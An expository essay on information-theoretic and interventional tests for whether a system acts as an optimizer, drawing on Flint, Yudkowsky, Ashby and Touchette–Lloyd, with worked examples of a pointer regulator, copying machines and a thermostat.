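Empowerment measures what an agent could bring about, regardless of what it is trying to do. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, as Abel and colleagues note, but that difference doesn't reveal where the driver is going. The distribution that gives the maximum doesn't reveal the agent's goals either. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats it as a way to score a situation, not as a model of what the person in it will do.

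Measuring actual behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because the number of bits doesn't show which outcome follows which action. The same amount of information flows from temperature to heater whether a thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold or is wired backwards and turns it on when the room is warm. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, construct pairs of controllers like these, with identical information measures and opposite results. They also prove that successful control requires some information flow when disturbances are unpredictable and call for different responses, unless the information can reach the output by another route.

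An agent that reliably pursues one outcome can even score badly. Suppose an agent on the grid always takes a fixed route to one corner and stays there. Its effective empowerment is zero, because its square determines its next move. Once it arrives, its one-step capacity is 1.58 bits, the lowest on the grid. Yet it reaches the same corner from every starting square, which only a test that varies the starting square would reveal.

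## Testing whether a system steers an outcome

An optimizer is a system that brings an outcome into a small target set from many different starting conditions, such as an agent that walks to the same corner of a grid from every starting square. A switch-like cause can have just as reliable an effect, but it doesn't correct the outcome when something else disturbs it. Specificity can help distinguish the two if the experimenter intervenes on the right variable, which is usually not the system's own action.

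This definition of an optimizer comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint describes an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. For example, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and if someone pushes it partway back up, it rolls down again. Similarly, a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate will reach the same answer even if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through.

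Billiard balls aren't an optimizer, because if someone moves one while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest in a new arrangement. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer either, although Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions would make it one. The cap keeps water in a small region of space, but a drop outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

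Filan also asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person could earn nothing without it. Flint answered that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, which may have no single part that does the optimizing. The liver is a switch-like cause of the person's income, because the person can earn only with a working one, so such a cause can be essential to an optimizer without being an optimizer itself.

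### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. The first step is to rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences. Then

optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces this share with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for instance if nobody acts. The two measures agree when all outcomes are equally likely by default.

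Optimization power and specificity can differ greatly. Suppose a machine can produce 2²⁰ different outcomes, and pressing a button makes it produce the best one. Pressing it has an optimization power of 20 bits. But the button can only be pressed or not pressed, so its specificity is at most 1 bit. Suppose instead that the machine has a dial with 2²⁰ positions, each producing a different outcome, and someone turns it at random. The dial's specificity is 20 bits, but the average optimization power of a turn is only about 1.4 bits.

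| Cause | Specificity | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| A button that secures the best of 2²⁰ outcomes | At most 1 bit | 20 bits |
| A dial with 2²⁰ positions, turned at random | 20 bits | About 1.4 bits on average |

Even the 1.4 bits aren't a sign of steering, because a system with many equally likely outcomes scores about that much on average by chance. If no two outcomes tie, half of all random turns score between 0 and 1 bit, a quarter between 1 and 2, an eighth between 2 and 3, and so on. The average is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

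A high score doesn't prove that a system steers. Someone who wins a lottery with 2²⁰ tickets scores 20 bits by luck. A reader's comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises a related problem with two adjacent buttons, one of which brings about the best possible world while the other produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more. The score covers the person, button and machine together, so we can't tell from it whether the person did any steering or the machine's builder had already done it all.

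The ranking of outcomes can also produce false positives. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if we suppose afterwards that someone wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that supposing a goal should shorten the description of what happens. Specifying a sequence of 30 tosses takes 30 bits, so specifying it as a goal saves nothing. But if the same sequence came up ten times, specifying it once would account for 300 bits of results.

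Yudkowsky adds that a coin that always lands heads needs no goal to explain it, because "it always lands heads" predicts the results just as well. Describing a system as an optimizer becomes useful when disturbing it makes its next steps hard to predict, but people can still predict where it will end up. Testing for this requires disturbing the system.

### A regulator with eight settings

Suppose a pointer on a circular dial starts at 0 and can stop at any position from 0 to 7. A disturbance turns it forward by D places, and a regulator then turns it forward by a further R places. Both D and R can be anything from 0 to 7. The outcome E is where the pointer ends up:

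E = D + R (mod 8),

where "mod 8" means that counting past 7 goes back to 0. The regulator has a goal g, observes the disturbance, and sets R = g − D (mod 8). If the goal is 3 and the disturbance is 5, the regulator turns the pointer 6 places. Since 5 + 6 = 11, the pointer goes past 0 and stops at 3.

Suppose all eight disturbances are equally likely, and an experimenter sets R at random instead of letting the regulator choose it. The pointer is equally likely to end up anywhere, whatever the value of R, so setting R gives 0 bits of information about E. As with the two switches on the staircase, averaging over contexts hides the cause's effect. If the experimenter also records D, each value of R leads to a different position for any given disturbance, and R has 3 bits of specificity.

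If the experimenter instead leaves the regulator running and sets its goal, the pointer stops at the goal every time, so the goal has 3 bits of specificity even if nobody records the disturbances. If the experimenter fixes the goal and sets the disturbance, the regulator cancels the disturbance, which therefore has 0 bits of specificity. With R fixed, nothing cancels the disturbance, and its specificity is 3 bits.

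| Variable the experimenter sets | Conditions | Specificity for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Action, R | Disturbances vary and nobody records them | 0 bits |
| Action, R | The experimenter records each disturbance | 3 bits |
| Goal, g | Regulator running, disturbances vary | 3 bits |
| Disturbance, D | Regulator running, goal fixed | 0 bits |
| Disturbance, D | Action fixed | 3 bits |

Setting the action is a poor test because intervening on R cuts the link from D to R that makes the device a regulator. The 3 bits in the second row show that the pointer responds to R, but that would also be true if R were a handle that nobody ever touched.

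Watching without intervening is no better. If the goal is always 3, the disturbance and the action both vary over all eight values while the pointer always stops at 3. The action is then uncorrelated with the outcome, even though the pointer would almost always stop somewhere else without it.

The experimenter should set both the goal and the disturbances. The system is steering the outcome if the outcome responds strongly to the goal and hardly at all to the disturbances, and the same disturbances have a large effect when the system's action is held fixed. The test with the action fixed is needed to rule out the possibility that the disturbances were too weak to matter.

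Most real regulators make mistakes. Suppose this one measures the disturbance correctly half the time, one place too high a quarter of the time, and one place too low a quarter of the time. The pointer then misses the goal as often as the loose radio dial misses the chosen station, so the goal's specificity falls to 1.5 bits. The disturbance's specificity is still 0 bits, because the errors are equally common whatever the disturbance. Zero means that the disturbance doesn't affect the spread of outcomes, but the pointer may still be unsteady. The experimenter should therefore also report H(E|ĝ), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once someone has set the goal, which is 1.5 bits here.

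### How much a regulator has to know

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that regulation has an upper limit. For the pointer, this limit follows from simple subtraction. Anyone who knows where the pointer stopped and how far the regulator turned it can work out the disturbance. The uncertainty about D therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about E and R together, which can't exceed the sum of their separate uncertainties:

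H(D) ≤ H(E,R) ≤ H(E) + H(R).

Rearranging gives Ashby's bound,

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

Suppose the regulator can turn the pointer only 0 or 4 places. Its action then has at most 1 bit of entropy. With eight equally likely disturbances, H(D) is 3 bits, so the regulator can't reduce the uncertainty about the outcome below 2 bits. It can reach that limit by leaving the pointer alone when the disturbance is 0 to 3 and turning it 4 places when the disturbance is 4 to 7. The pointer then always stops at 0, 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability.

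Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that if a regulator reacts the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ. It also subtracts a constant, K, for passive buffering. If thick walls made eight kinds of weather feel like four inside a house, K would be 1 bit, and a two-setting heater could reduce the remaining 2 bits to 1.

A large choice of actions isn't enough, because the regulator has to match them to the disturbances. If it turned the pointer at random, H(R) would be 3 bits and Ashby's bound would allow perfect regulation, but the pointer would still end up anywhere. A stricter bound excludes this case. For any given action, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, so H(E|R) = H(D|R). Since H(E) is at least as large as H(E|R),

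H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

The amount of regulation therefore can't exceed the information the action carries about the disturbance, which is zero if the action is random. Ashby's book describes the limit similarly, as the amount of information a channel can transmit. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) relates the law to Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove.

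In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd extended the idea to actions that reduce uncertainty even when the controller acts blindly. Engineers call blind action open-loop control and action based on measurement closed-loop or feedback control. Let X be the state of a system, X′ its state after the action, and C the controller's choice of action. The bound is

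H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction that blind action can achieve and I(X;C) is the information the controller has gathered about the system. Turning the pointer by a fixed number of places never reduces the uncertainty about its position, so ΔH_open is zero and any reduction has to come from measurement. A spring that pulls the pointer back to 0 from anywhere removes all 3 bits of uncertainty without measuring anything.

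The bound allows one bit of information to add more than one bit of control. Suppose 20 lamps are each on or off at random. One of two buttons turns them all off and the other does nothing. A coin toss decided which button works, and a label identifies it. The lamps and the label together have 21 bits of uncertainty. Pressing the left button without reading the label leaves 11 bits, a reduction of 10. Reading the label first and pressing the working button leaves only the 1 bit for the label, a reduction of 20, which is 10 bits more than without reading it.

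The bound still holds because Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines ΔH_open as the largest blind reduction from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. If the left button were certain to work, pressing it blindly would remove 20 bits, so ΔH_open is 20 bits and the bound is 21.

Optimization power can increase just as sharply. If the goal is to have as few lamps on as possible, reading the label raises the average score from about 10.6 bits to 20, and more lamps would make the increase larger. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, LessWrong, 2023) likewise concludes that a single observed bit can allow arbitrarily many bits of optimization. The amount of information a controller gathers is therefore a poor guide to how much it achieves.

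A controller can also gather information without improving the outcome. Suppose a lamp should be off but is on 10% of the time, and a sensor misreads it 10% of the time. A controller flips the lamp's switch whenever the sensor reads "on". Afterwards, the lamp is on exactly when the sensor was wrong, which is still 10% of the time. The controller has gathered 0.21 bits about the lamp's initial state without making the lamp any more likely to be off.

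When regulation works perfectly, the outcome carries no information about the regulator's actions. Touchette and Lloyd prove a version of this for systems where every action reduces uncertainty by the same amount, whether or not the controller measures first. In such systems, a feedback controller makes full use of its information only if its action and the outcome share no information afterwards. The pointer meets this condition. Ranking regulators by the observed mutual information between their actions and the outcome would therefore put a perfect regulator last.

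Entropy also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. A regulator that is always off by the same four places leaves no more uncertainty than one that is always right. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to convex cost functions, which can penalise large errors more than small ones.

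### The same information with opposite results

LuValle and colleagues, in their preprint, calculate the least information that a simple regulator needs to succeed. A fair coin toss decides which of two challenges occurs. A sensor detects the challenge, an internal channel passes on the reading, and an actuator produces one of two responses. The regulator succeeds if the response matches the challenge. If it fails with probability ε, which must be less than one-half, then each of the three links must carry at least

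1 − h(ε) bits,

where h(ε) is the entropy of a split between ε and 1 − ε. A regulator that succeeds 90% of the time needs at least 0.53 bits at every link, and one that never fails needs a full bit.

The proof requires an unpredictable challenge that calls for different responses and has no other route to the output. It also requires independent noise at each link and no hidden common cause of neighbouring links. LuValle and colleagues stress that the result doesn't apply to passive protection. A thick wall can keep a house warm without information about the weather, just as the spring can return the pointer to 0.

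Having enough information doesn't guarantee that a controller will succeed. In one matched pair, both controllers had error rates of 10% in the sensor, 5% in the internal channel and 10% in the actuator, but one acted on the reading and the other did the opposite.

| Measure | Corrective controller | Inverting controller |
|---|---|---|
| Information from challenge to sensor | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
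| Information through the internal channel | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Information from action to response | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Successes in 100,000 trials | 78.8% | 21.2% |

A success rate of 78.8% requires at least 0.25 bits of information at each link, so the corrective controller has more than enough. The inverting controller has exactly the same amount. It fails far more often than the 50% expected from guessing, which it couldn't do without information about the challenge.

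The inverting controller fails at its task, but it still steers, towards the wrong outcome. Suppose an experimenter chooses at random between the two controllers and records whether the response matches the challenge. The choice of controller has 0.25 bits of specificity for whether they match, while the challenge has none. The choice of controller therefore works like a setting for the goal, and the challenge works like a disturbance that both controllers largely cancel. Flint gives a similar example of a robot that moves a ball to the lowest point in a valley. Reversing a sign in its code could make it move the ball to the highest point just as persistently.

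Reversing a sign can also destroy regulation. If the pointer's regulator set R = g + D, its action would still carry 3 bits about the disturbance, but the outcome would be g + 2D, so every disturbance would move the pointer twice as far. Intervening on the goal and the disturbance would reveal the fault, because the goal's specificity would fall from 3 bits to 1 and the disturbance's would rise from 0 to 2.

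The preprint also describes experiments with cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to fixed rules. The researchers flipped single cells and measured how far the changes spread and how long they lasted. On a "coupling" scale from 0 to 2, the typical pair of rules scored 0.004, but one rule scored 0.12 despite having no task to perform. LuValle and colleagues point out that a mechanism that repairs damage would erase such a change, so a short-lived response isn't evidence that nothing is in control. How a system responds to disturbances is therefore no more reliable a sign of regulation than the amount of information is.

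### A copying machine, a random dial-turner and a thermostat

We can check which tests pick out optimizers by applying them to four devices whose behaviour is already clear. The first is a copying machine that turns the pointer by g places whatever the disturbance, just as a photocopier reproduces smudges on the glass along with the page. The second is a copying machine that does the same in a sealed room that no disturbance can enter. The third is a random dial-turner that ignores both the goal and the disturbance. The fourth is an idealised thermostat with eight temperature settings, which brings a room to the chosen temperature in any of eight kinds of weather by turning a heater on or off. If the heater were left alone, each kind of weather would produce a different temperature.

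| Device | Goal set, no disturbances | Goal set, disturbances vary | Disturbance set, device running | Disturbance set, action fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-value regulator | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Copying machine | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Sealed copying machine | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random dial-turner | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| On/off thermostat | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

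In calm conditions, the copying machine is as specific as the regulator, so a test that varies only the goal would not distinguish it from an optimizer. When disturbances vary, the copying machine's response to the goal disappears because it does nothing to cancel them. The sealed copying machine still responds perfectly, but the last column shows that the disturbances would have made no difference anyway, so it had nothing to correct.

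The random dial-turner matches the regulator in the last two columns. Disturbances don't affect its results because they are already as random as they can be. Only its lack of response to the goal shows that it isn't steering. Someone who tested robustness by checking whether disturbances changed the distribution of outcomes would wrongly count it as an optimizer.

The thermostat passes the test, even though its heater is a switch with at most 1 bit of specificity each time it is set. If the thermostat could set the heater only once a day, then by Ashby's bound it could reduce eight equally likely temperatures to no fewer than four. It can do better because it switches the heater repeatedly. How finely a system can adjust each action is therefore not evidence of whether it is an optimizer.

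Average optimization power can also distinguish these devices if the experimenter fixes the ranking of outcomes in advance and varies the disturbances. If the best outcome is the one that matches the goal, the regulator and the thermostat score 3 bits every time. The random dial-turner and the unsealed copying machine score about 1 bit on average, as expected by chance. The sealed machine also scores 3 bits, so this test needs a further check that the disturbances matter.

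Measuring optimization power requires a known goal, while measuring specificity requires only a variable that the experimenter can set. If a regulator's goal dial were wired backwards, so that a setting of 3 brought the pointer to 5, the dial setting would still have 3 bits of specificity. The interventions would show that the system steers, and the table of settings and outcomes would show where it steers to, but detecting the wiring error would require comparing the outcomes with what someone wanted.

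Some optimizers have no goal that anyone can set. Flint uses "retargetability" to mean how easily a very small change can give a system a different target while leaving it equally robust. A robot is retargetable because a few changes to its memory can give it a new goal. A ball in a valley isn't, and Flint places trees in between because changing the shape of a tree's leaves requires changing the genes in all of its cells. A strong response to changes in the goal is therefore evidence of a retargetable optimizer, but a system that shows no response may still be an optimizer.

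If someone fixed the pointer regulator's goal permanently at 3, the experimenter could still compare the effects of disturbances with the regulator running (0 bits) and with its action fixed (3 bits), but the results would be the same for the random dial-turner. The two would differ in the entropy of the outcome, H(E), which is 0 bits for the regulator because its pointer always stops at 3, and 3 bits for the dial-turner because its pointer can stop anywhere.

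Whether the ball in the valley or the pointer on a spring counts as an optimizer depends on the definition. Both weakly meet Flint's conditions. By Yudkowsky's standard, there is no need to mention optimization when a simple mechanical description predicts the result. *Defining optimization*, a research wiki page, states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted. Even without an agreed definition, the interventions can measure how well a system holds an outcome against a given set of disturbances.

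A test result holds only for the disturbances tried. Flint notes that a self-driving car may recover if someone moves it to a different part of the road, but not if someone alters critical code in its computer. The car would therefore look robust or fragile depending on which disturbance an experimenter chose. Adding more disturbances can also change the result, even if the device is working properly. The pointer's regulator has eight actions, which is enough for eight disturbances. On a dial with 16 positions and 16 equally likely disturbances, the same eight actions would leave at least 1 bit of uncertainty about where the pointer stops.
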